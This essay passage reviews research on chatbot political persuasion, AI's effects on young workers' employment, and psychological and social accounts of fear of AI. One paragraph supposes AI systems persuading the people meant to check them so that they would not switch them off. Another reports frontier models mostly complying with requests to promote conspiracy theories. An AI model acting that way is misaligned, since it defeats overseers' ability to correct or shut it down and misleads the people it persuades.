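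Suppose an advertisement reaches 500 out of 1,000 voters and persuades 1 percent of them. A chatbot persuades 10 percent of the voters who talk to it, but only 10 do. The advertisement wins five votes and the chatbot wins one. If 200 voters were already asking the chatbot about politics, it would win 20 votes without being any more persuasive.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial threat to democracies yet, because campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily than they could expand persuasion by chatbot. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. This is evidence that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them, but the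 difficulty for campaigns is getting voters to start the conversation.

It may be getting easier for AI to reach people with political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. They also cite reports, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, that political campaigns and covert influence operations have used AI to exchange text messages with voters.

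These reports show that campaigns are trying AI, but they don't show that it has changed an election result. Experimental evidence indicates that AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasiveness on the choice of candidate may differ from what they measured. A campaign that held AI conversations with voters in January could expect little effect by November, though the effect wouldn't need to last if the conversations took place in the final week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

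### Whether people end up better informed

AI persuades largely by giving people information, as teachers and good newspapers do. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a human debater made roughly three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. If four in five of the AI's claims were accurate, a participant would hear about 30 true claims and seven false ones, compared with three true claims from a perfectly accurate, uncoached debater. Which participant would be better informed depends on what the false claims were about and whether people can take in 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

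It also depends on what the conversation replaces. Much political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a chatbot doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. In the same experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants couldn't be relied on to notice the difference, because they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

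The strongest evidence for the hopeful case is that AI has repeatedly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to theories about events that are still developing, when people have had less time to settle on an explanation. People are also more cautious about what they post than about what they believe, so AI that argues for the truth could improve what everyone else reads, even if AI that argues for falsehoods changes just as many minds.

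AI can also improve political discussion without persuading anyone. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), some people had an AI assistant that suggested how to word their messages in an argument with a political opponent. Their opponents had a better opinion of the conversation, and both sides became more willing to let the other speak, though nobody's position on the policy changed.

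### Rival persuaders, listeners and everyone else

The canvassers come closest to fitting the subgroup view. If a charity can raise three times as much with AI, it has little reason to pay people to send text messages, although the experiments don't show whether AI would also outperform canvassers who go door to door. The charity's beneficiaries gain, but some of that money might otherwise have gone to other charities. In the petition experiments, talking to AI made people 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to give money to the organisation behind the petition instead of an alternative charity. If every charity used such a system, part of the effect would cancel out, as with much of the spending on faster trading.

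AI can harm the people it persuades without ever competing with them. Fraud is the clearest case, and until now it has needed a person to keep up each conversation with a victim. Other victims may never complain. A man who signs up for a poor pension because a chatbot convinced him it was good may go on recommending it to his friends.

If a few people control the most persuasive AI, everyone else may lose. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could afford more of it, as they can already afford more advertising. But AI could also help a small group of tenants argue as well as their landlord's lawyers. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. That weakens any monopoly on persuasion, but it also helps people who want to get around the safeguards on the largest models.

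Even if everyone could use the best models, the companies that build them would decide what the models argue for. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked four models to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Most people would prefer GPT-5.2's behaviour, but a company that can make its model refuse to argue for a conspiracy theory can also make it refuse to argue for a tax on AI companies, and users might not notice that those arguments were missing.

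On the whole-humanity view, AI systems could also act on their own behalf to persuade people, including those who are supposed to check them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already faced this problem with the OpenAI model that helped them. When AI causes harm in finance or science, people have to notice it and agree on a response. If a system could reliably talk them out of their concerns, they wouldn't try to switch it off.

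## Which groups of workers have lost so far

Lost work is easier to trace than a changed opinion because it shows up in payrolls, job advertisements and unemployment surveys. By late 2026, economists had data from these sources covering the four years since ChatGPT's launch. They disagree about what the data show, partly because they measure different things.

### Exposure, displacement and pay

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI can do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. Displacement is the loss of work or income because a machine now does the task. Workers can be exposed without being displaced. Lost work and lost pay appear in different statistics.

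Suppose ten translators earn 40 each and AI can do all of their work. All ten are fully exposed, but they lose nothing if their clients keep paying them the same amount. If the clients replace three of them, those three lose 120 in total and the other seven keep their pay. If all ten keep their jobs but accept 28 each, they also lose 120 in total. A count of jobs would not show the pay cut, and the average pay of working translators would not show the loss to the three who were replaced. Neither measure would show the loss to a graduate who hoped to become a translator but never found an opening.

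A common measure of an occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could help someone finish in half the time or less. It doesn't measure whether employers will replace workers in highly exposed occupations or give them more to do.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, not yet peer reviewed, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. But people don't always know why they were laid off, and they can't report losing a job that an employer decided not to advertise.

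### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns workers just starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

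For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as other jobs, there would have been 110, so employment was 19 percent lower than it would have been (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent.

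Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment among workers of all ages grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent across the sample. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, and young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave.

The group that has lost is therefore smaller than the subgroup view implies. If AI outperforms a 23-year-old customer service agent, it presumably outperforms a 45-year-old at many of the same tasks, but it is mostly the younger one who can't get hired. One possible reason is that AI is better at replacing knowledge people get from textbooks than knowledge they get from experience. How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude to do in each occupation, and found that youth employment fell where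 people mostly handed tasks over to it, but not in the same way where they mostly used it to help with their own work.

Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, so there is no sign yet of the fall in wages towards the cost of computing power that occurs in Restrepo's model. But the figures leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions. They also don't show the loss to someone who trained as a programmer and settled for a job in a shop. Her pay may be normal for a shop assistant but much less than she expected to earn.

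Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Among the youngest workers, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of people with degrees in each occupation halved it to about 9 points, which by the usual standard could be due to chance. But if AI replaces what universities teach, it will hit occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education will hide some of its effect.

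The sample may also exaggerate what happened nationally. By 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources nearly agreed about professional, information and financial services, so the evidence is strongest for office work. They disagreed most about education, health and public administration.

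### Remote work as an alternative explanation

Young people might have lost junior openings even without AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. New employees who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. Jobs that people can do from home, such as software development, also tend to be more exposed to AI than jobs they can't, such as electrical work.

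Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI and remote work predicted almost the same fall in the share of hires who were junior. Within firms, that share fell about 1.6 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, but only about 0.45 points more once they controlled for remote work. The corresponding figure for remote work dropped only from about 1.9 to 1.6 points when they controlled for AI.

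They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted towards experienced workers more than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. The timing supports them too. The economist David Deming points out in forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

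Occupations exposed to only one of the two causes help separate them. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks can rarely work from home, but AI can do much of their work. In the payroll data, young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs of this kind. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Lambert and Schindler rely largely on online résumés and define juniors by job title and work history, whereas the payroll study defines them by age.

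Other American studies are just as divided. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used government records and found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers and that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly. But some of the change began around the start of the pandemic. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (described in Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

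Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, since hardly any employer was using a chatbot in early 2022. AI more plausibly explains why the payroll gap kept growing, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The causes may also reinforce each other, because a firm whose staff already exchange all their work as files and messages can more easily hand some of it to AI. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they don't rule out strong effects from AI.

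### Why graduate unemployment hasn't spiked

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US survey data from June, July and August 2026 to check whether unemployment had risen among recent graduates, as one might expect if AI were keeping young people out of jobs. It had not spiked compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

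This is compatible with the payroll gap. In the payroll data, roughly 570 of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed jobs at the start. An 11 percent fall would remove 63 of those jobs, and 10 percent growth among the other 430 would add 43. Total employment would fall by only 20, about a third of the loss in exposed jobs. Some of those 20 people may be studying or working for firms outside the sample, and the rest would raise unemployment by at most two points over more than three years. A rise that small and gradual would not look like a spike, and it would be hard to detect because the government's monthly survey includes few people of any given age in any given occupation. Chandar explains this advantage of payroll data over the survey in an interview with Thompson, *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*.

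Unemployment among young graduates has risen over the last three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. But it has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests the job market is weak for young people in general, in addition to any effect AI has had.

Employers that use AI heavily don't seem to be shrinking either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI had 12 percent more entry-level staff two years after adopting it. This is evidence against the idea that firms simply buy AI and stop hiring. But successful firms can afford both more AI and more staff, and they may be taking customers from competitors that are cutting jobs.

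### Evidence from other countries

German data show a pattern similar to the American payrolls. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the ifo Institute reported in November that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment grew by 1.8 percent in those occupations and shrank by 6.4 percent in the least exposed ones, so exposure was no disadvantage for German workers as a whole. Some of the fall among the young may come from people staying in education longer or from there being fewer people in that age group.

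In France, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026). These figures count only new hires, so they look more dramatic than figures for everyone in a job. The underlying study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that fewer contracts were ending too. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively was about the same as at other firms.

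Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, found no disproportionate harm to the young across the EU. The share of newly hired young people entering occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025. But Eurofound grouped everyone from 15 to 29 together, which could hide a loss among people in their early twenties. It also classified occupations by how much people used AI, not by what AI could do.

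The evidence is much thinner for poorer countries. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a study by Ando and colleagues of online job advertisements in 110 economies. After ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for occupations more exposed to AI declined relative to those for less exposed ones, but junior jobs didn't decline significantly more than senior ones. But online advertisements cover only a small part of the job market in countries where most people find work informally.

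The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that about 11 percent of workers in low-income countries were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 34 percent in high-income countries. A farm labourer in Malawi is unlikely to lose work directly to a chatbot. But a call centre worker in Manila could lose her job because a company in Ohio bought one, and that loss would not appear in American payroll records.

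### Karp's claim about who loses power

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said in March 2026 that AI weakens the economic power of humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters and strengthens that of vocationally trained voters, who are often men.

Some evidence suggests that automation affects women's jobs more than men's. The International Labour Organization estimated that in high-income countries, the jobs most exposed to automation made up 9.6 percent of women's employment and 3.5 percent of men's, largely because so many women do clerical work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment fell more steeply among young women than young men.

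But the jobs that AI can't easily do aren't mainly men's. In the least exposed American occupations, men mostly do manual work such as roofing, while women clean or work in healthcare, for example as care assistants.

The claim about the humanities is weaker, because much of the textbook knowledge that AI seems to replace is mathematics, law and data analysis. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites Federal Reserve figures in which computer science graduates, like those in anthropology and art history, have some of the highest unemployment rates. This fits research by Westby and colleagues, described by Rost and Stephany, which found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. The junior vacancies that remained required more experience. Still, degree subject is a poor guide to exposure, since a history graduate can go into advertising and a physicist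 into banking. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) therefore traces the graduates of each subject to the occupations they usually enter.

People without degrees are also at risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, youth employment also fell in the most exposed jobs. The employment gap in these occupations extended to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. As for Karp's winners, young people's employment has grown in the least exposed jobs, but their pay hasn't risen faster than other workers' pay. Electricians' bargaining power could fall if young people who would have become accountants train as electricians instead.

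None of these studies records how anyone votes, so Karp's prediction about political power depends on guesses about who does which job, who loses it, and whether that hurts the party they support. People who lose money don't necessarily lose influence, and may be more likely to vote.

Exposure also hurts some people more than others because some can change jobs more easily. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which exposed groups could adapt. A well-paid software developer has savings and marketable skills. An office clerk in a small town may have neither, and a 55-year-old has less time to benefit from retraining. So a group with smaller measured job losses could still suffer more from each one.

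Freelancers can lose work without anyone recording a dismissal. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a fall of about 21 percent in freelance advertisements for writing and programming between 2023 and 2025. Many translators and illustrators also work freelance, so payroll studies largely miss them. The drop in advertisements is a bad sign, but it doesn't show how much freelancers' incomes fell, because regular clients seldom advertise.

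### Whether the losses are spreading

So far, the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties trying to enter occupations exposed to AI, though remote work may have caused much of this. Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs and pay. This pattern fits the subgroup view better than the ownership view, under which most people would already be losing. However, neither view is a prediction about 2026 in particular.

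A few findings suggest that the losses may be wider. In one version of the payroll sample, workers aged 26 to 30 show a gap of about 7 points between the most and least exposed occupations, but in the main version the gap is 5 points and could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. A lasting rise in layoffs would mean that AI was displacing people who already had jobs, not only keeping newcomers out.

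In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about their hiring over the next two years. The managers expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring most, but they expected it to reduce the hiring of experienced workers too, whereas Rost and Stephany had predicted that it would increase demand for them. In an experiment in the same survey, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the work required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Junior employees who do that kind of work may therefore be safer, at least until managers trust AI with it. The managers were reporting their intentions, and firms often change their plans.

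Falling pay in the jobs least exposed to AI would be another important sign. If many people who cannot find office work move into shops, care homes and building sites, wages there could fall even though AI has not outperformed anyone in those jobs. A fall in total employment would be even more serious, because it would suggest that people were running out of other jobs to move to.

The ages of those affected will be harder to interpret as they get older. Someone who was 24 in 2023 and still hasn't had a first job in her field by 2029 will then be 30, so the gap in employment will appear among 30-year-olds even if AI has become no better at replacing them. To distinguish this from new displacement, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and check whether those who did get a first job are keeping it.

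## Psychological explanations of the fear

About 3 percent of American workers in the YouGov survey said they had lost a job to AI. Far more people fear losing one, so most of them must fear something that hasn't happened to them. Psychologists have run experiments to learn what people find threatening about capable machines, and whether they feel the threat as individuals, as members of a group or as human beings. Other writers think the fear comes from a mistake about what machines are like.

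### Intergroup threat theory

The psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan developed intergroup threat theory to explain prejudice between groups. The theory holds that people become more hostile to an outgroup ("them") when they think it threatens their ingroup ("us"). A realistic threat is a perceived danger to the group's safety, jobs or resources. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what members believe makes their group distinct or worthy. If immigrant electricians offer to work for less, local electricians may feel a realistic threat. Someone whose job is safe may still feel an identity threat when the shop signs on her street change to another language.

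Researchers who apply the theory to machines usually treat robots or AI as the outgroup and all of humanity as the ingroup. This partly assumes that people see AI as a threat to everyone, when they might instead worry about themselves or their own profession. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, a study of patients' willingness to accept medical AI, separates some of these worries. It measured the realistic threat to a group by asking whether AI would make it harder for medical graduates to find jobs, and the threat to a patient's own identity by asking whether AI would overlook what was special about her condition. A patient could easily worry about how AI would treat her without worrying about medical graduates' jobs.

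### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether people feel more threatened by robots that outperform them. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. Some participants saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, modeled on its engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is easy to tell apart from a person. In a pilot study, people had judged the two robots about equally capable.

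In half of the videos, the robot and a narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that robots could do these things. Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened people (from 1 to 7) and how much they supported robotics research (from 1 to 10).

| Robot in the video | Claim about ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
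|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | No comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid | No comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Being told that robots outperform humans made people feel more threatened only if the robot looked almost human. It made no significant difference with the less humanlike NAO, although the researchers had expected an effect regardless of the robot's appearance. They suggest that people saw NAO as a tool under human control, but could not rely on looks or superior ability to distinguish themselves from an android that outperformed humans. Films such as *Terminator* may also have taught people to fear androids.

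If people were thinking only about jobs, the robot's face shouldn't have mattered, because a robot that can lift more boxes takes the same warehouse job whatever it looks like. The fact that it did matter points towards identity threat. But the android raised both kinds of threat, and people who reported more of one usually reported more of the other (correlation 0.65), so both scales may partly have picked up a general unease. The questions were also about threats to humans in general, so participants couldn't say that robots threatened only the people they outperformed.

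The experiment used only two robots, which may have differed in other ways, such as how friendly or repulsive they seemed. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) used pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots, and again found that humanlike machines trouble people partly because they blur the line between human and machine. It isn't obvious what this implies about chatbots, which have no face but talk like people.

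People also react to how much control they would have over a machine. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They described the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. Participants who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds. They also disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these attitudes, but realistic threat often explained more.

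This result hardly needs a special psychological explanation, since a machine that can ignore an order is more dangerous than one that can't. It also resembles what people who think AI threatens all of humanity say they fear, which is losing control of AI rather than being outperformed by it.

### What people call essentially human

When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they studied this reaction. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using language and logic, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as morality, humour and love. The 200 people surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly more capable on the shared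 ones.

About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

People who read about advances in AI may rate love and morality as more essential to being human because they feel that their species' identity is threatened. When machines catch up in reasoning, people can still see humans as special by putting more weight on these other attributes, much as Turing thought people wanted to believe in human superiority. But Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, and participants rated logic as just as essential after reading about machines that use it. The higher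 ratings for love and morality may not come from fear either, since an article about a machine that reasons without feeling anything may simply remind readers how much feelings matter.

Santoro and Monin did this work before most people had used a chatbot. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances, and what people will consider human once AI has acquired more of the traits seen as distinctively human. One of those traits was having a personality, which Microsoft's Sydney arguably had in early 2023.

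### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

A machine may hurt an individual's pride less than another person would, even if it threatens humanity's image of itself. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) asked people to imagine a company replacing its employees with either robots or other workers. According to *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019), 67 percent of participants preferred human replacements when they imagined others losing their jobs, but only 40 percent did when they imagined losing their own.

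The research comprised 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports the same effect among people who had recently become unemployed. Big Think describes a survey of 296 manufacturing workers, about a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. They also preferred to be replaced by robots rather than by other people.

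Granulo and his co-authors explain the reversal by saying that people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. A translator who loses her job to another translator may conclude that she isn't good enough, but she is less likely to conclude this if a machine replaces her. Participants also thought that robots were worse for their economic future. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that the threat to people's self-worth outweighed this worry when they thought about their own jobs.

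They may have been choosing against their own interests. Someone who loses a job to another person can look for similar work elsewhere, but a machine that can do her job may soon do it at every other company. The preference for robots might also make workers slower to resist. Fuchs suggests that employee representatives may object less to job losses from automation than to those from other causes, such as outsourcing. If so, people could let AI take over one occupation after another because no single loss feels humiliating.

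In 2019, participants were mostly imagining something that might happen later. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, published in 2026, argues that the prospect of being replaced by AI threatens people's identity at work. People express who they are through their daily tasks and dealings with colleagues, and they expect to lose these if AI takes over their role. This argument is compatible with the earlier finding, because a translator loses her daily work whether a person or a machine replaces her. It suggests that machines can threaten her identity even if she never compares herself with them.

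### Whether robots bring people together

People who see robots as an outgroup might start to see all humans as one ingroup. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants. They reasoned that Christians and Muslims have different beliefs but are at least both made of flesh and blood.

In one experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about having an immigrant, or someone of a different religion, race or sexual orientation, as their doctor, boss or child's spouse, or as a politician or military commander. Half of them also rated an advanced humanoid robot for the same roles. That half rated the human outsiders about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

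In another study, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and could give each worker a bonus of up to $200. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from chance.

Jackson and colleagues think robots reduce prejudice by making people identify with humanity as a whole. They asked 583 people to write a short essay about the growing robot workforce, what they had for breakfast or a time they felt anxious. Everyone then sorted 12 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and left-wing extremists, into the same box as themselves or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put an average of one more group in their own box than the others did, but they weren't less prejudiced overall. A final study of 607 people, using a different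 measure, found a stronger sense of closeness to humanity and more favourable views of outsiders.

The combined effect of the six studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of it may have nothing to do with feeling threatened, since almost anyone seems more acceptable as a son-in-law when compared with a robot. The correlations in the first study are even weaker evidence. People who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about other groups, but for part of the analysis the researchers scored each answer relative to the person's average. This method can produce negative correlations by itself, because if someone's score for robots is above her average, some of her other scores have to be below it.

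In Jackson and colleagues' own data from 37 countries, however, prejudice increased more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes similar findings from the psychologist Adam Waytz and his colleagues. People who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* points out that native-born workers often see immigrants as competitors for jobs, and automation leaves fewer jobs to compete for.

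To explain the conflict, Jackson and colleagues suggest that people feel closer to one another when they think of robots as a separate kind of being, but not when they think of automation as an economic change, like self-checkout tills. AI that takes over translation or bookkeeping is much more like a self-checkout than a humanoid robot. People may therefore be least likely to feel united where AI is taking work.

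Chatbots that seem to have feelings could make people treat each other worse. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI has social and emotional abilities, people see it as having a humanlike mind, though a lesser one than a person's. They then judge human employees by the same lower standard and are more likely to mistreat them. The effect was weaker when the AI also had abilities that no human has. AI that seems alien may instead bring people together.

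### Fears in 20 countries

The fear that AI will do a job badly is different from the fear that it will outperform us. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) found that people fear AI in an occupation more when they think it lacks the psychological traits the job requires. This perceived mismatch also helped predict how fears of AI in different occupations varied between countries.

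Suppose a woman thinks a judge needs a fairness score of 9 out of 10 and a journalist needs 6, and she gives AI a 5. The gap is 4 points for the judge and 1 for the journalist, so she should be more afraid of AI judges than of AI journalists. If AI became fairer and she noticed, both gaps would shrink and she should be less afraid. The theory of identity threat predicts the opposite, because people seem less special when AI has more human virtues. Both could be true of the same person, who might want an AI caregiver to be kind and still find its kindness disturbing.

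According to a summary of the study *Fears about Artificial Intelligence*, fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially of AI judges and doctors, and lower in Japan, China and Turkey. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite earlier research in which Japanese people disliked androids more than Americans did, although another study found few differences. Disliking humanlike machines and fearing AI at work may therefore be largely separate reactions.

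Dong and colleagues consider some of these fears legitimate but think others may stop people from using a beneficial technology. Their finding is a correlation, which may arise partly because people who already fear AI rate it as unfair. Even so, it shows that much of what people call fear of AI could be ordinary doubt about whether it is fit for a particular job.

### Pinker on projection

Pinker says people project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligent machines. He bases this mainly on how evolution shaped human motives, not on studies of people who fear AI.

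If Pinker is right, people who fear AI should tend to think it has something like a human mind. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports how 975 participants rated the minds of 26 entities, including several kinds of AI. They placed the AIs' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants. They thought ChatGPT could feel about as much pleasure and pain as a rock. But they judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people can blame a machine for harm without thinking it has much of an inner life.

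These are averages for everyone in the study, and people who are very afraid of AI may see it as having more of a mind. The android experiment gives projection some support, because people may assume that something with a human face has human motives. But it measured how threatened people felt, not what they thought the robot wanted.

The research on job replacement is some evidence against Pinker's explanation. If people saw machines as rivals for status, losing a job to one should hurt their pride about as much as losing it to a person, and it seems to hurt less. But Pinker was writing mostly about authors and technologists who predict an AI takeover, and their reasons may be quite different from those of participants in online experiments.

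### Hanson on strange descendants

Hanson attributes the fear to a different bias, prejudice in favour of one's own group. He thinks people fear future AIs for being strange, although future humans will be strange to us too.

The finding that robots can make people feel closer to the rest of humanity fits this account, because it suggests people easily come to see machines as "them". But in the experiments with androids, people felt more threatened by robots that looked more human. If they feared strangeness, the less human robots should have frightened them more. Hanson could reply that he means strange values and ways of life, not strange appearances.

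A fair test for prejudice would describe a future society of humans and a future society of AIs with the same unfamiliar values, the same power over people alive today and the same likelihood of using it to harm them. If people still feared the AIs more, Hanson would have good evidence of prejudice. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. The experiment with autonomous robots varied whether the robots could disobey, but the ability to disobey is a reason to think robots more dangerous as well as a reason to see them as outsiders.

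## Social explanations of the fear, and whether they discredit it

Psychologists look for the source of the fear in how people think about machines. Other critics look at who the frightened people are, what they own and what they could lose. These critics are mostly concerned with the fear that superintelligent machines will escape human control and destroy us. They usually take AI's present harms, such as discrimination, seriously.

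### Fear of capitalism

Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, begin with the oil industry, which nobody seems able to stop. Workers run the wells and boards decide where to drill, but a company would soon replace a chief executive who gave up profit by pumping less. The pursuit of profit therefore works like a will that belongs to nobody. People find this hard to imagine because every other will they have encountered belonged to somebody. They also find it hard to read a chatbot's text without imagining an author. Blix and Glimmer suspect that in both cases people imagine a superintelligent machine that, like a company, wants more of the same thing without limit.

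On this account, the fear varies with class. A chief executive may feel the drive for profit as her own will. An AI researcher who could lose his job for discussing risks feels it as a threat, and many other workers already feel it as a loss of freedom.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument about technology executives. He takes up Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang points out that every start-up wishes it could grow exponentially and destroy all its competitors, as this AI does. He thinks the executives have unconsciously imagined a devil that behaves like their own companies. He also thinks their fear is probably genuine. If it were a ploy to distract people from how companies sell user data to advertisers, he argues, Mark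 Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that anyone can find resemblances like this. Some Hollywood celebrities who warn about global warming have behaved terribly, but nobody concludes from this that carbon dioxide is harmless. He also says Chiang has the history wrong, because the theory came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and from Yudkowsky, and scientists such as Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did.

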